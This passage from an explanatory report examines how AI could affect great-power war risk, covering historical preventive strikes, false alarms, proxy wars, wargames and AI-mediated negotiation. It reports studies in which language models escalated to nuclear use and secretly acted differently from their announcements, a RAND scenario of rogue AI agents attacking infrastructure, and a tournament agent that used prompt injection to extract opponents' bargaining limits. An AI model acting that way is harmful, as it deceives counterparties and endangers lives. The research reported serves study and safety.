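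A better offer might still have failed. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and he had reason to fear that an authority with a Western majority would inspect his country and control its energy supply. The table on the timing of an AI enforcer is based on the assumption that the weaker side would accept a large enough guaranteed share, but Stalin may have thought that nothing the United States could offer was as safe as having the bomb. The episode suggests that a shock can quickly put radical plans on the agenda, but a leader offering to share control should expect the rival to keep building anyway.

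### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Governments have shown less restraint towards weaker countries. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (the political scientist who favours a faster transition to AGI) examined cases from 1941 to 2000. They counted both attacks on nuclear programmes and attacks that governments had seriously considered. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had fought the other country before, if its government was highly autocratic, and if its foreign-policy interests were very different from their own. Governments that felt threatened enough were also willing to accept serious consequences.

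All three conditions describe how the United States might see a Chinese AI programme. The two countries fought in Korea, China is autocratic, and their interests diverge over Taiwan and much else. But China can retaliate far more severely than most countries that governments have attacked.

| Target | What happened | How the target could have hit back |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | The United States rejected preventive war | By invading western Europe |
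| China, 1963–64 | The United States considered a strike and decided against it | By fighting American forces and allies in Asia |
| China, 1969 | The Soviet Union hinted at a strike and then negotiated | With a few nuclear weapons and a huge army |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel destroyed a reactor | Hardly at all, because it was fighting Iran |
| North Korea, 1994 | The United States considered a strike and then negotiated | By shelling Seoul |
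| Syria, 2007 | Israel destroyed a reactor | With missiles, but it denied having had a reactor |
| Iran, 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed several sites | With missiles, after its allies and air defences had suffered heavy losses |

**China.** The prospect of a Chinese bomb alarmed President Kennedy. In 1963 his envoy in Moscow asked whether the Soviet Union would help to stop it, but Nikita Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials also considered air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan. In 1964 a State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack, which might also miss some facilities and would probably only delay the programme. In September President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested a bomb the next month.

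The feared disaster did not follow. China remained much weaker than the United States, and President Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years later. In this case, a sober estimate of the new weapon's likely effects was enough to prevent an attack.

After deadly border fighting between the Soviet Union and China in 1969, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on Chinese nuclear sites. The Americans made their disapproval public. China agreed to talks that autumn, and the Soviet Union did not attack. The Soviet threat may have helped persuade China to negotiate, but it also pushed China towards the United States.

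**Iraq.** Israeli leaders believed that the French-built reactor at Osirak would help Saddam Hussein make nuclear weapons. They wanted to attack before it contained fuel, since bombing a working reactor could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in June 1981, and Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not strike back.

The attack was a military success, but its effect on Iraq's ambitions is disputed. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq did not yet have a dedicated weapons programme and started a secret one in response to the attack. The new programme had to use a slower and more difficult method. The bombing may therefore have delayed an Iraqi bomb while making Saddam more determined to get one.

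**Iran.** Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, while Iran and the United States were negotiating over the nuclear programme. It bombed facilities and killed military commanders and nuclear scientists. The United States joined in nine days later, dropping its largest conventional bombs on buried enrichment plants. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and some at an American base in Qatar. A ceasefire ended the fighting after 12 days.

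The timing of Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 fits the idea that a state is more likely to be attacked when it has been weakened. Israel had badly damaged Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally on Israel's border, the previous autumn, and had destroyed some of Iran's air defences. Waiting would have given Iran time to rebuild.

The bombing severely damaged the programme but made it harder to observe. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The attack did not end the confrontation either, and the United States went to war with Iran in 2026. Similarly, anyone who attacked a rival's AI programme might destroy the data centres and still not know where the rival had kept copies of its models.

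Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, so its attacks helped preserve a regional nuclear monopoly. These attacks support the RAND ranking better than the American case does. Together, the cases suggest that a state with a nuclear monopoly is most dangerous to rivals that are too weak to retaliate effectively.

Nuclear weapons don't deter every kind of attack. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's reactor at Dimona. They missed, and Israel did not retaliate. No government has tried to destroy another's established nuclear arsenal, but a few have risked limited attacks on countries that had one. Planners could see a strike on a data centre as a similarly limited attack.

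### The Cuban missile crisis and the treaties after it

In 1962 the Soviet Union was far behind the United States in long-range missiles. Khrushchev secretly sent shorter-range ones to Cuba, partly to protect its communist government and partly to narrow the gap. He expected the Americans to discover the missiles only when they were ready for use, but a spy plane photographed the sites in October, before they were finished.

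Kennedy's advisers considered an air strike, an invasion and a naval blockade. Military leaders wanted to bomb the missile sites in Cuba quickly, because they would be harder to destroy once operational. Kennedy chose the blockade, which gave both governments time to think. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a private one to remove American missiles from Turkey. Secrecy let Kennedy make a concession that would have been hard to defend at home.

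During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion. Kennedy later put the chance of war at between one in three and one in two.

Cooperation followed quickly. The two governments set up a direct communications link, the "hotline", in June 1963 and signed a treaty that August banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and agreed to the first limits on long-range missiles and missile defences in 1972. The Belfer Center credits the later agreements and summits with building some trust as well as reducing the risk of an accident.

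The crisis was not the only cause. Negotiations on a test ban had begun in 1958. The Soviet Union also responded to its humiliation by building missiles, and agreed to limit them only once it had roughly caught up. Hatz reports a similar explanation for why the Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed. By 1968 each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

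Relying on a near-disaster to make rivals more cautious would be a mistake. Suppose the annual risk of war is 1%, and a crisis that ends peacefully would halve it for the next 20 years. Without the crisis, the total risk over those years is about 18%. If the crisis has a one-in-three chance of causing a war, the total rises to about 40%. The crisis makes the rivals safer overall only if its chance of causing a war is below about 10%. Governments can also draw the wrong lesson from surviving. According to Rendall and colleagues, the absence of a nuclear war so far has led governments to behave as if deterrence will never fail.

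The hotline was agreed within eight months of the crisis, but the first limits on long-range missiles took nearly ten years. If the interim period lasted five years, rivals might manage the equivalent of a hotline after a frightening AI incident but run out of time for anything more demanding. Even the successful treaties were fragile, and the United States left the one on missile defence in 2002.

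### Which conditions apply to the United States and China

Allison's labels fit the AI race badly. He treats China as the rising power, but American companies have usually led in AI, so a breakthrough could make the stronger country even stronger. Chan points out that Allison's theory cannot predict whether a dominant state becomes more aggressive when its lead grows. A growing American lead could give China the motive for preventive war, though the United States could have that motive if China caught up and moved ahead. Both governments might even think they were the one in decline, since nobody can measure AI capability well.

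| What helped to keep the peace | Example | Does it apply to the United States and China? |
|---|---|---|
| The target could inflict terrible damage | The Soviet Union after 1945 | Yes, as long as both trust their nuclear forces to survive |
| The growing power did not threaten its rival's survival | The United States around 1900 | Only if leaders doubt that AI could bring total dominance |
| The declining power had a more urgent enemy | Britain, which feared Germany | No, because each sees the other as its main rival |
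| Concessions did not leave the giver defenceless | British concessions in the Americas | For some trade disputes, but perhaps not for limits on AI |
| Leaders saw no deadline for acting | The American decision on China in 1964 | Only if AI progress is gradual or its effects look modest |

The ability to retaliate is the most encouraging of these conditions, because the United States and China both have it and it was absent or weak in most of the cases that ended in an attack. But it did not prevent war in 1914, when every great power had a large army and knew that its enemies would fight back. German leaders thought they could win anyway, which is much harder to believe when the enemy has nuclear weapons.

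Britain's example is of limited use here because its leaders could give up influence in the Caribbean and still defend London. If Chinese leaders believed that an American superintelligence would leave them unable to defend Beijing, no concession elsewhere would help. China and the United States could still reduce the number of other disputes that might start a war, as Britain and the United States did.

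Germany, which remained peaceful after 1990, is another partial model. According to the Belfer Center, German leaders reassured their neighbours by joining European institutions and keeping their armed forces small relative to their economy. They could do this because the United States protected them. Neither the United States nor China has a stronger protector. The Pope helped Spain and Portugal divide their claims, and both kings feared excommunication. An AI enforcer might one day play that role, but no existing institution has comparable authority over the United States and China.

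Deadlines could be the most important difference between a slow and a fast transition. In 1914, German generals feared that Russia would complete its rearmament by 1917. In 1981, Israel wanted to bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor before it was loaded with fuel. The American officials who decided against bombing China's nuclear facilities in 1964 saw no comparable moment after which they would be helpless. A forecast that superintelligence will arrive in a particular year can create a deadline even if the forecast is wrong.

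Allies could also draw the two countries into a war that neither had planned. Chan compares Taiwan, which the United States supports, with Serbia in 1914. Wan (2026), in *Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap?*, argues that alliances are a more direct cause of such wars than shifts in power. He thinks that President Trump's weakening of American alliances, and China's reluctance to form binding ones, make war less likely. That is plausible for quarrels that the United States could stay out of, but weaker commitments could make war over Taiwan more likely. In July 1914 Britain had not made clear that it would fight for France and Belgium, and Bethmann gambled until the last days of the crisis that Britain would stay neutral.

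## Escalation by error or delegation, and what simulated crises show

A large war could also start without any government planning to stop a rival's rise. Rival governments might mistake an accident for an attack, let their machines respond to each other faster than people could intervene, or back opposite sides in a war elsewhere. No two nuclear powers have yet had a crisis in which both relied heavily on advanced AI, so researchers have simulated such crises, with either officials and experts or AI models making the decisions.

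### How a crisis could escape control

American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week, as Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang report in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026). Somebody had to assess each alarm before ruling it out. If each alarm had a one in 100,000 chance of leading to war, 144 alarms a year would create a 1.4% risk of war over ten years. If leaders had less time to check and that chance rose to one in 10,000, the ten-year risk would be 13% with the same number of alarms.

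One person's doubts can be enough to stop a false alarm from leading to war. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false, partly because he expected a real attack to begin with far more missiles. If an AI system had reported the attack with 98% confidence, he might have found it harder to disagree because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement.

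AI is most likely to mislead people in unfamiliar situations. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) warns that systems trained on data can behave unpredictably in situations their training did not cover. A crisis between two countries that both have new AI weapons would be unfamiliar to everyone. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a related worry that defence planners will rely on brittle recommendations from systems whose workings they cannot inspect.

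*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But these promises don't cover conventional weapons, which both sides would probably use first, or the AI systems that summarize intelligence for leaders.

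Human control can also become a formality. Kempkey and colleagues report that Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Checking each one for ten minutes would take about 50 full-time analysts. An army can find that many analysts in a long war. In the first hour of a naval battle, commanders might have to choose between letting machines fire unchecked and losing their ships. If both sides let the machines fire, the result could be the kind of "flash war" that Brundage fears.

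Rivals, terrorists or third countries could also supply false evidence, such as a fake video of an admiral ordering an attack or a missile hitting a passenger ship. Kempkey and colleagues cite research finding that synthetic media can fabricate provocations, hide who was responsible and leave governments less time to decide. Digital labels that record where a video came from would help, but many genuine videos would not carry one.

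Cyberattacks are easy to blame on the wrong party because the attacker can work through computers in another country. A government that retaliated whenever it was 80% sure of the culprit would hit the wrong target one time in five, assuming its estimates were accurate. AI agents could also launch a serious attack that no government ordered, and the victim's government might find it hard to believe that no one had ordered it.

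### How smaller wars could draw in great powers

Most research on AI and war concerns direct confrontations between great powers. Kempkey and colleagues argue that this neglects civil wars, proxy wars and fighting between smaller states. They break the risk that such wars escalate directly into four factors:

$$P = R_{\text{war}} \times R_{\text{inv}} \times R_{\text{esc}} \times (1-R_{\text{de}})$$

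These are the rate of smaller wars, the share of them in which great powers back opposing sides, the share of those that create serious pressure to escalate, and the share of those that governments fail to defuse.

Kempkey and colleagues do not put numbers on the factors, but an invented example shows how they interact. Suppose five smaller wars begin each year, great powers take opposing sides in 20% of them, 5% of those produce a dangerous confrontation, and governments defuse 95% of the confrontations. The annual risk is then 0.25%. If governments defused only 90%, the risk would double to 0.5%, just as it would if the number of smaller wars doubled.

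During the Cold War, the superpowers backed opposing sides in dozens of conflicts without going to war with each other directly. Kempkey and colleagues take this record seriously, but think the risk was high and was managed successfully, sometimes only barely. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, the US Air Force rushed Minuteman missiles at Malmstrom, a base in Montana, onto alert with a single launch control centre and no coded locks, so one crew could physically have launched them without permission. In a study of 58 cases in which a great power had committed to defending an ally, the adversary escalated anyway 41% of the time.

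The superpowers' 44 years without a war cannot show how high the risk was, because even with a 0.5% chance of war each year, they would have had an 80% chance of avoiding one. The record also looks worse if China counts as a major power, because the Korean War began as a local conflict and led to American and Chinese troops fighting each other for more than two years.

Several current disputes could follow the same path. Chinese ships have confronted Philippine vessels near Second Thomas Shoal in the South China Sea, and the United States is bound by treaty to defend the Philippines. India and Pakistan now have rival great powers behind them, which Kempkey and colleagues say was not the case in the Cold War. At least six outside states have supported sides in Sudan's civil war. AI infrastructure can also create new connections. During the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, Iranian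 drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates that served customers from rival camps, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*.

Kempkey and colleagues identify four things that helped to contain these pressures during the Cold War. AI could weaken each of them.

| What restrained the superpowers | How it helped | How AI could weaken it |
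|---|---|---|
| Direct channels between governments | Leaders could explain an accident | Fake messages and videos make explanations harder to believe |
| Hours in which to decide | Officials could check reports before acting | Automated attacks leave less time |
| Loose control over local allies | A superpower could distance itself from what an ally did | Shared surveillance and targeting tie it to the ally's attacks |
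| Mutual recognition of nuclear red lines | Each side knew what to avoid | An autonomous weapon might cross a line by mistake |

Fighting through proxies can limit escalation, because it lets a great power pursue limited aims while denying involvement. Russia did this in eastern Ukraine from 2014. Its confrontation with NATO became much more dangerous when it invaded openly in 2022. Cheap autonomous weapons could make proxy wars easier to start and to deny, so their overall effect is unclear.

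Smaller wars can also raise tension even if they don't escalate. When Azerbaijan attacked in 2023, Russia was busy in Ukraine and did not protect its ally Armenia, which then turned towards the West. Changes like this leave great powers with new commitments that an opponent may test.

Smaller wars also let militaries test weapons in combat. Kempkey and colleagues are nearly certain that these wars speed the development and spread of military AI, but leave open whether this makes great-power war more likely. In Ukraine, cheap drones have inflicted ruinous losses on massed armoured attacks, which fits Fearon's guess that AI will favour defenders.

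Kempkey and colleagues think smaller wars raise the risk of a large war, but they are less sure that they raise it by much. The estimated annual risk of 1% to 2%, based on two centuries of wars, already includes large wars that began as small ones, so adding a separate figure for them would count them twice. AI raises the total risk only if it makes small wars more common, draws great powers into more of them, or makes the resulting crises harder to defuse.

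### What people do in simulated crises

RAND has run the largest known series of exercises about AGI crises. According to Girven, who works on the project, his team ran nine scenarios a total of 52 times in about a year. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders spent a combined total of more than 1,400 hours playing them. Each session lasted two hours, so there were about 13 players per session on average.

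RAND ran the scenario "Robot Insurgency" four times. In it, rogue AI agents carry out a worldwide cyberattack, and players acting as a committee of the US National Security Council diagnose the problem and recommend a response to the president. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report that players wanted very different, incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or somebody else. Many also thought that current capabilities would be inadequate and that a rogue AI this widespread might be almost impossible to stop.

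This is useful evidence about how a war could start by mistake. The damage was the same in every case, so the choice between retaliating against China and asking for its help depended on who was responsible, which investigators might need weeks to determine. The players asked for faster ways to identify an attacker, stronger infrastructure and a detailed plan prepared in advance. Stronger infrastructure would help even if identification stayed slow, because leaders would be under less pressure to act before they knew whom to blame.

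A companion report with the same title covers another scenario, "Two Moonshots". Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that players who saw an advantage in reaching AGI first wanted a more aggressive response. This matches the RAND study of preventive attack, in which leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than its actual effects, though RAND produced both.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, an exercise about possible AI futures, played over four years. The facilitators repeatedly saw AI races destabilize relations between the players, and concluded that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding disaster. These are their impressions, not a count of outcomes, so they are better evidence of how a race can go wrong than of how often it would.

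Few of these exercises have enough runs for their results to be given as percentages. If an outcome has a 50% chance of occurring in a game, there is still a 6% chance that it won't occur in any of four runs. The larger problem, which more runs would not solve, is that a game differs from a crisis. Its designers decide what goes wrong, and its players know that nobody will die. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, add that games strongly bias people towards action. Players with two hours are likely to want something to happen, whereas a real president can wait for a day.

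Girven says RAND's aim is preparedness rather than prediction. The exercises are good for that because they can reveal options planners had overlooked and gaps in their information.

### When AI models make the decisions

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had AI models play the leaders of eight invented countries, choosing diplomatic and military actions over a series of turns. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, most models escalated, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. Some entered arms races, and a few games ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

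*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared how language models and more than 100 national-security experts handled the same fictional crisis between the United States and China, in which players had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with details of the scenario. They also failed to reflect the backgrounds and preferences of the people they were meant to represent. When the researchers had a model simulate a team's discussion, the imaginary players hardly engaged with one another. Lamparth and colleagues advised against using language models for real decisions of this kind.

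The most dramatic results come from Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included disputes over resources, threats to an alliance and fear of a first strike.

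On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their options ran from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the software replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and only that player knew it was an accident.

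| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | Reached full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Tactical weapons are smaller and meant for the battlefield, while strategic strikes target the enemy's homeland. Only Gemini deliberately chose full strategic war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times through simulated accidents, although it had already chosen extreme actions on those turns.

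A widely repeated figure of 95% needs some care because sources apply it to both nuclear threats and actual use, which are very different. In Payne's results, both sides made nuclear signals, a category that includes alerts and posturing, in 95% of the games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) describes the same figure as threats of nuclear strikes, while League and Dawson cite Payne for tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. The percentages in the table imply that about three-quarters of the players used tactical weapons, which is compatible with at least one side doing so in nearly every game.

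GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It used tactical weapons in all of them, compared with 17% of open-ended games. It was so restrained in open-ended games that it never won, but it won 75% of the games with a deadline, sometimes by escalating suddenly near the end. The deadline games also had different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The pattern resembles the danger of deadlines in real rivalries, such as Germany's fear that Russia would finish rearming by 1917.

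No model used any of the eight available actions that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. Threats more often provoked escalation than compliance. When both models had a reputation for doing what they said, the conflict escalated faster, which is the opposite of what deterrence theory usually predicts.

### Why the models escalated

The scoring may explain part of this, because every one of Payne's games had a winner, and some ended when one player knocked out the other with a nuclear strike. Real governments can settle for a compromise that neither side calls a victory, and a leader who starts a nuclear exchange may see their own country destroyed.

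League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a contrary result. They gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries and let each side set its own aims. The players carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. After one side received new tactical nuclear weapons, the players avoided war again, this time without any demonstrations. When League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, nuclear war followed.

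This suggests explicit goals can drive escalation. But League and Dawson played each version only a few times, and their players described their moves freely, while Payne's chose from a list. League and Dawson accept they cannot tell which difference mattered. In an earlier essay, *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) blamed the models' training data, which contain much about coercion and nuclear strategy and relatively little about calming a crisis. Both explanations could be right, since an instruction to win might lead a model to draw on the most aggressive strategies in its training data.

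Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, ran a much larger test. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight American and Chinese models recommended actions from a fixed list and answered every version of each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers in all. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers and making nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

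These models also chose from a list, so a list alone probably does not explain Payne's results. Part of the difference is that Payne's players had many chances to use nuclear weapons. His games averaged about 16 turns, and a 2% chance on each turn would add up to 28% over a game, still far below the rates he observed. The rest of the difference presumably comes from having an opponent, a deadline or something to win.

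The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea but only 10% when advising the United States. Some of the variation between countries may reflect real differences in policy, since many of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic strike raised the rate of such recommendations for three of the eight models, by four to eight percentage points. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

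A model that is cautious in a crisis may still refuse to cooperate on arms control. Claude was among the least forceful models in the crisis scenarios but refused arms-control cooperation more often than five of the other seven. GLM and Gemini refused it about 70% of the time. Some of these refusals may be due to the test, which offered only "cooperate" and "do not cooperate". When Jensen and colleagues let the models reject both options on a small sample of questions, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers and proposed cooperation with conditions each time. This is closer to how governments negotiate, and more hopeful than the original scores.

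None of these experiments gives the probability that an AI-advised government would start a war. Jensen and colleagues did not put the same questions to experts, so nobody knows how often people would have recommended a nuclear threat. Many runs can measure precisely how one model behaves in one set-up, but they don't show that the set-up resembles a real crisis. Models may also repeat history instead of responding to the current situation. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

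The experiments show that the same model can be passive or reckless depending on the task. A defence ministry that tested a model only on open-ended questions might approve it and then be surprised by its advice in a crisis with a deadline. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of one scenario with a single model, varying only the model's goals and how it chooses moves. Those runs would cost little and would show which explanation is right.

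### Whether AI advice could reduce misperception

AI might instead help leaders understand each other. It could compare a suspicious radar signal with thousands of other measurements, translate a rival's statements accurately, or show that an alarming troop movement happens every spring. One argument in the CSIS analysis is that AI could help a state see risks it would otherwise miss. Kreps hopes that AGI will make rivals' reactions easier to predict, and Kempkey and colleagues think that better early warning could offset some of the new dangers or even outweigh them.

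Payne's games provide some evidence for this. In the open-ended ones, Claude's predictions of its opponent's next move were off by an average of only 85 points on a scale up to 1,000. But the models made their worst mistakes when an opponent changed its behaviour. In one game, Claude was close to victory with one turn left and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another game, Gemini warned that its opponent's empty threats might conceal preparations for a real attack, but still predicted no attack. An adviser that is usually right could be dangerous if leaders stop questioning it.

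Asking a model the same question several times would reduce the instability. If each answer has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the majority of five answers is wrong only about 6% of the time. Repetition would not correct a bias that affects every answer, so a government would also need to compare different models and have people argue against their conclusions.

Better warning systems also help only if people respond to them sensibly. Suppose AI eliminated nine out of ten false alarms, leaving American officers with about 14 a year instead of 144. If they became ten times as likely to believe each remaining alarm, the risk of an accidental war would be unchanged. Software that checked a warning in one minute instead of ten would give a president nine more minutes to think, unless faster weapons on the other side had already shortened the time available by as much.

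## Experiments on AI-assisted negotiation and agreement

AI advisers might make a crisis worse, but other AI tools could help rivals settle their disputes before a crisis starts. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026) describes several such tools. Researchers have tested parts of them, mostly on members of the public discussing politics and on AI systems haggling over the price of items such as a chair.

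### What the tools would do

In automated negotiation, each side would explain its aims to an AI delegate, and the delegates would bargain through a neutral AI mediator. The mediator could receive both sides' secrets and propose a deal without revealing them. This would address the problem of private information. For example, two governments might each publicly insist on controlling an entire strait when both would settle for safe passage. The mediator could discover this without either government having to admit it first.

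Forethought concedes that parties will sometimes benefit from misleading the mediator. This problem is most serious when the parties' military strength is secret, as Baliga and Sjöström's survey showed, so the mediator would need a way to check what the parties tell it.

An AI arbitrator would collect the evidence in a dispute, hear both sides, explain its decision and, where possible, enforce it by releasing money from escrow or imposing a penalty. Between states, this could keep a dispute over an alleged treaty violation from becoming a crisis. But it would do little about the commitment problem, because a state that had become much stronger could ignore the ruling unless it had handed over something valuable in advance, such as the AI chips that Patell and Guest suggest keeping abroad.

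In confidential monitoring, an AI auditor would read one side's private records, answer only the questions both sides had agreed on, report whether anyone had tried to mislead it, and then delete its copy of the data. This would ease the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspections can reveal too much. Devices on AI chips could do some of this monitoring, but an auditor could also read budgets, orders and emails.

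| Tool | Cause of war it addresses | What hostile states would need |
|---|---|---|
| Automated negotiation | Private information about aims and limits | Delegates that a rival cannot trick or hack, and a mediator that neither side controls |
| Arbitration | Disputes over whether someone broke a deal | Reliable evidence about events in the physical world, and a penalty that a stronger state cannot escape |
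| Confidential monitoring | Fear of secret cheating | An auditor that cannot leak secrets and can recognize forged records |

Forethought says the security needed for high-stakes negotiation is not possible today. It ranks six tools roughly by how achievable they are and puts confidential monitoring last. Hostile states probably need that tool most, because without it a mediator cannot check claims about military strength and an arbitrator has to rely on whatever evidence the parties supply.

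The auditor would have to be extremely reliable. If it checked a treaty every week and wrongly reported a violation 1% of the time, a country that complied perfectly would still have a 41% chance of being falsely accused at least once within a year.

### Mediation between people who disagree

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of AI mediation, which involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, named their system the "Habermas machine" after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

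Groups of about five people wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, a second predicted how each member would rank them, and the system chose the statement that won a simulated election. The members then criticized the statement in private, and the system revised it.

In 75 groups, the AI and a human mediator each wrote statements for members to compare. The mediator was a randomly chosen participant who received some training and a bonus for writing popular statements. Members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. AI mediation also left groups less divided, with larger majorities on one side of a question. The difference between the two sides' shares of members grew by about eight percentage points, but it did not change in 75 other groups whose members only read and rated each other's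 opinions.

Eight points is a modest effect. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the measure by 40 points, so the average effect is about one switch for every five groups on each question. The same team organized a citizens' assembly of 200 people, in which opinions on Brexit did not change. Views also seemed to converge in rounds where the human mediator beat the AI, which suggests that the benefit may come from a mediator, human or AI, consulting everyone privately.

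President Carter used a similar method at Camp David in 1978, when he took successive drafts back and forth between the leaders of Egypt and Israel. But a good draft alone might not have been enough. The United States also gave both countries large amounts of aid, and an international force that included American troops later monitored the Sinai peninsula.

The Habermas machine would need changes before it could mediate between two rivals. Its election uses rankings. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) prefer these to measures of how strongly people feel, partly because participants might exaggerate. But two governments that rank every proposal in the opposite order produce a tie. Objecting also gave participants more influence in the original experiment, where minority opinions made up 29% of the total but had a weight of about 36%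 in the revised statements. A government that noticed this could object to every first draft, however fair it was.

According to the 2026 review, there has been relatively little empirical work on how well language models support deliberation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that a system built to maximize consensus may conflict with Habermas's own idea of deliberation. Another critic, Palomo Hernández, points out that the choice of training data and voting rule favours some views of what deliberation is for. Rival governments would probably argue as hard over these choices as over the dispute itself.

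People may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which participants were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

Those who do take part still have to read and write a lot, which limits how many people AI can bring together. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf instead. But AI systems can be poor substitutes for the people they represent. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) also includes a small classroom study of 20 people discussing AI in hiring. Participants with and without experience of job hunting began with different views, and discussion closed about three-quarters of the gap. AI versions of the same people closed only about a third as much. So simulated groups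 can report too much agreement on one task and too little on another, and a government that used them to predict a rival's response could make either mistake.

Mediation can be useful even when nobody changes their mind. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized trial in which some participants in divisive online conversations had an AI assistant that suggested ways to word their messages. The partners of those participants rated the conversations more highly, and both sides became more willing to let political opponents speak, but their positions on policy stayed the same. Similar help with wording might keep a message between two governments from sounding like a threat, though it would not resolve the dispute behind it.

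### AI systems as negotiators

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson et al., 2025) describes the largest test of AI negotiators, a tournament in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI agents. The agents, which all ran on the small model GPT-4o-mini, held about 120,000 negotiations over a tenancy, a job offer and the sale of a chair.

Agents instructed to be friendly reached more deals, while those instructed to be assertive got more from each deal they made but reduced the total value the two sides created. If the alternative to a deal is war, reaching one matters more than getting the best terms, which favours the friendly approach. However, a government might not accept a delegate that routinely conceded more.

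The agent that claimed the most value hid commands in its messages that made opponents reveal their bargaining positions, a trick known as prompt injection. It then pressed them whenever they asked for more than the minimum they had revealed. In the earlier example of a disputed territory, the weaker state would accept as little as 10% but might hope to get 30%. If its delegate revealed that minimum, the stronger state could insist on 90%. The result would still be peace, but a government that feared such a trick would not trust an AI to negotiate for it.

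Other agents rated that agent in the 4th percentile. The best all-round agent prepared carefully before each negotiation and had protection against opponents who tried to extract its plans. It reached a deal 81% of the time, one of the highest rates in the tournament. Failing in nearly one negotiation in five does little harm when the parties are negotiating over a chair, but it would be alarming if failure meant war.

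It is unclear how far these results apply to people. In a separate part of the competition, 259 people negotiated with the agents, and their ratings of the experience correlated moderately with those given by other AI agents. Vaccaro and Curhan call the wider evidence on this question mixed in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (2026). They propose using large AI tournaments to find promising approaches, then testing those approaches on smaller groups of people.

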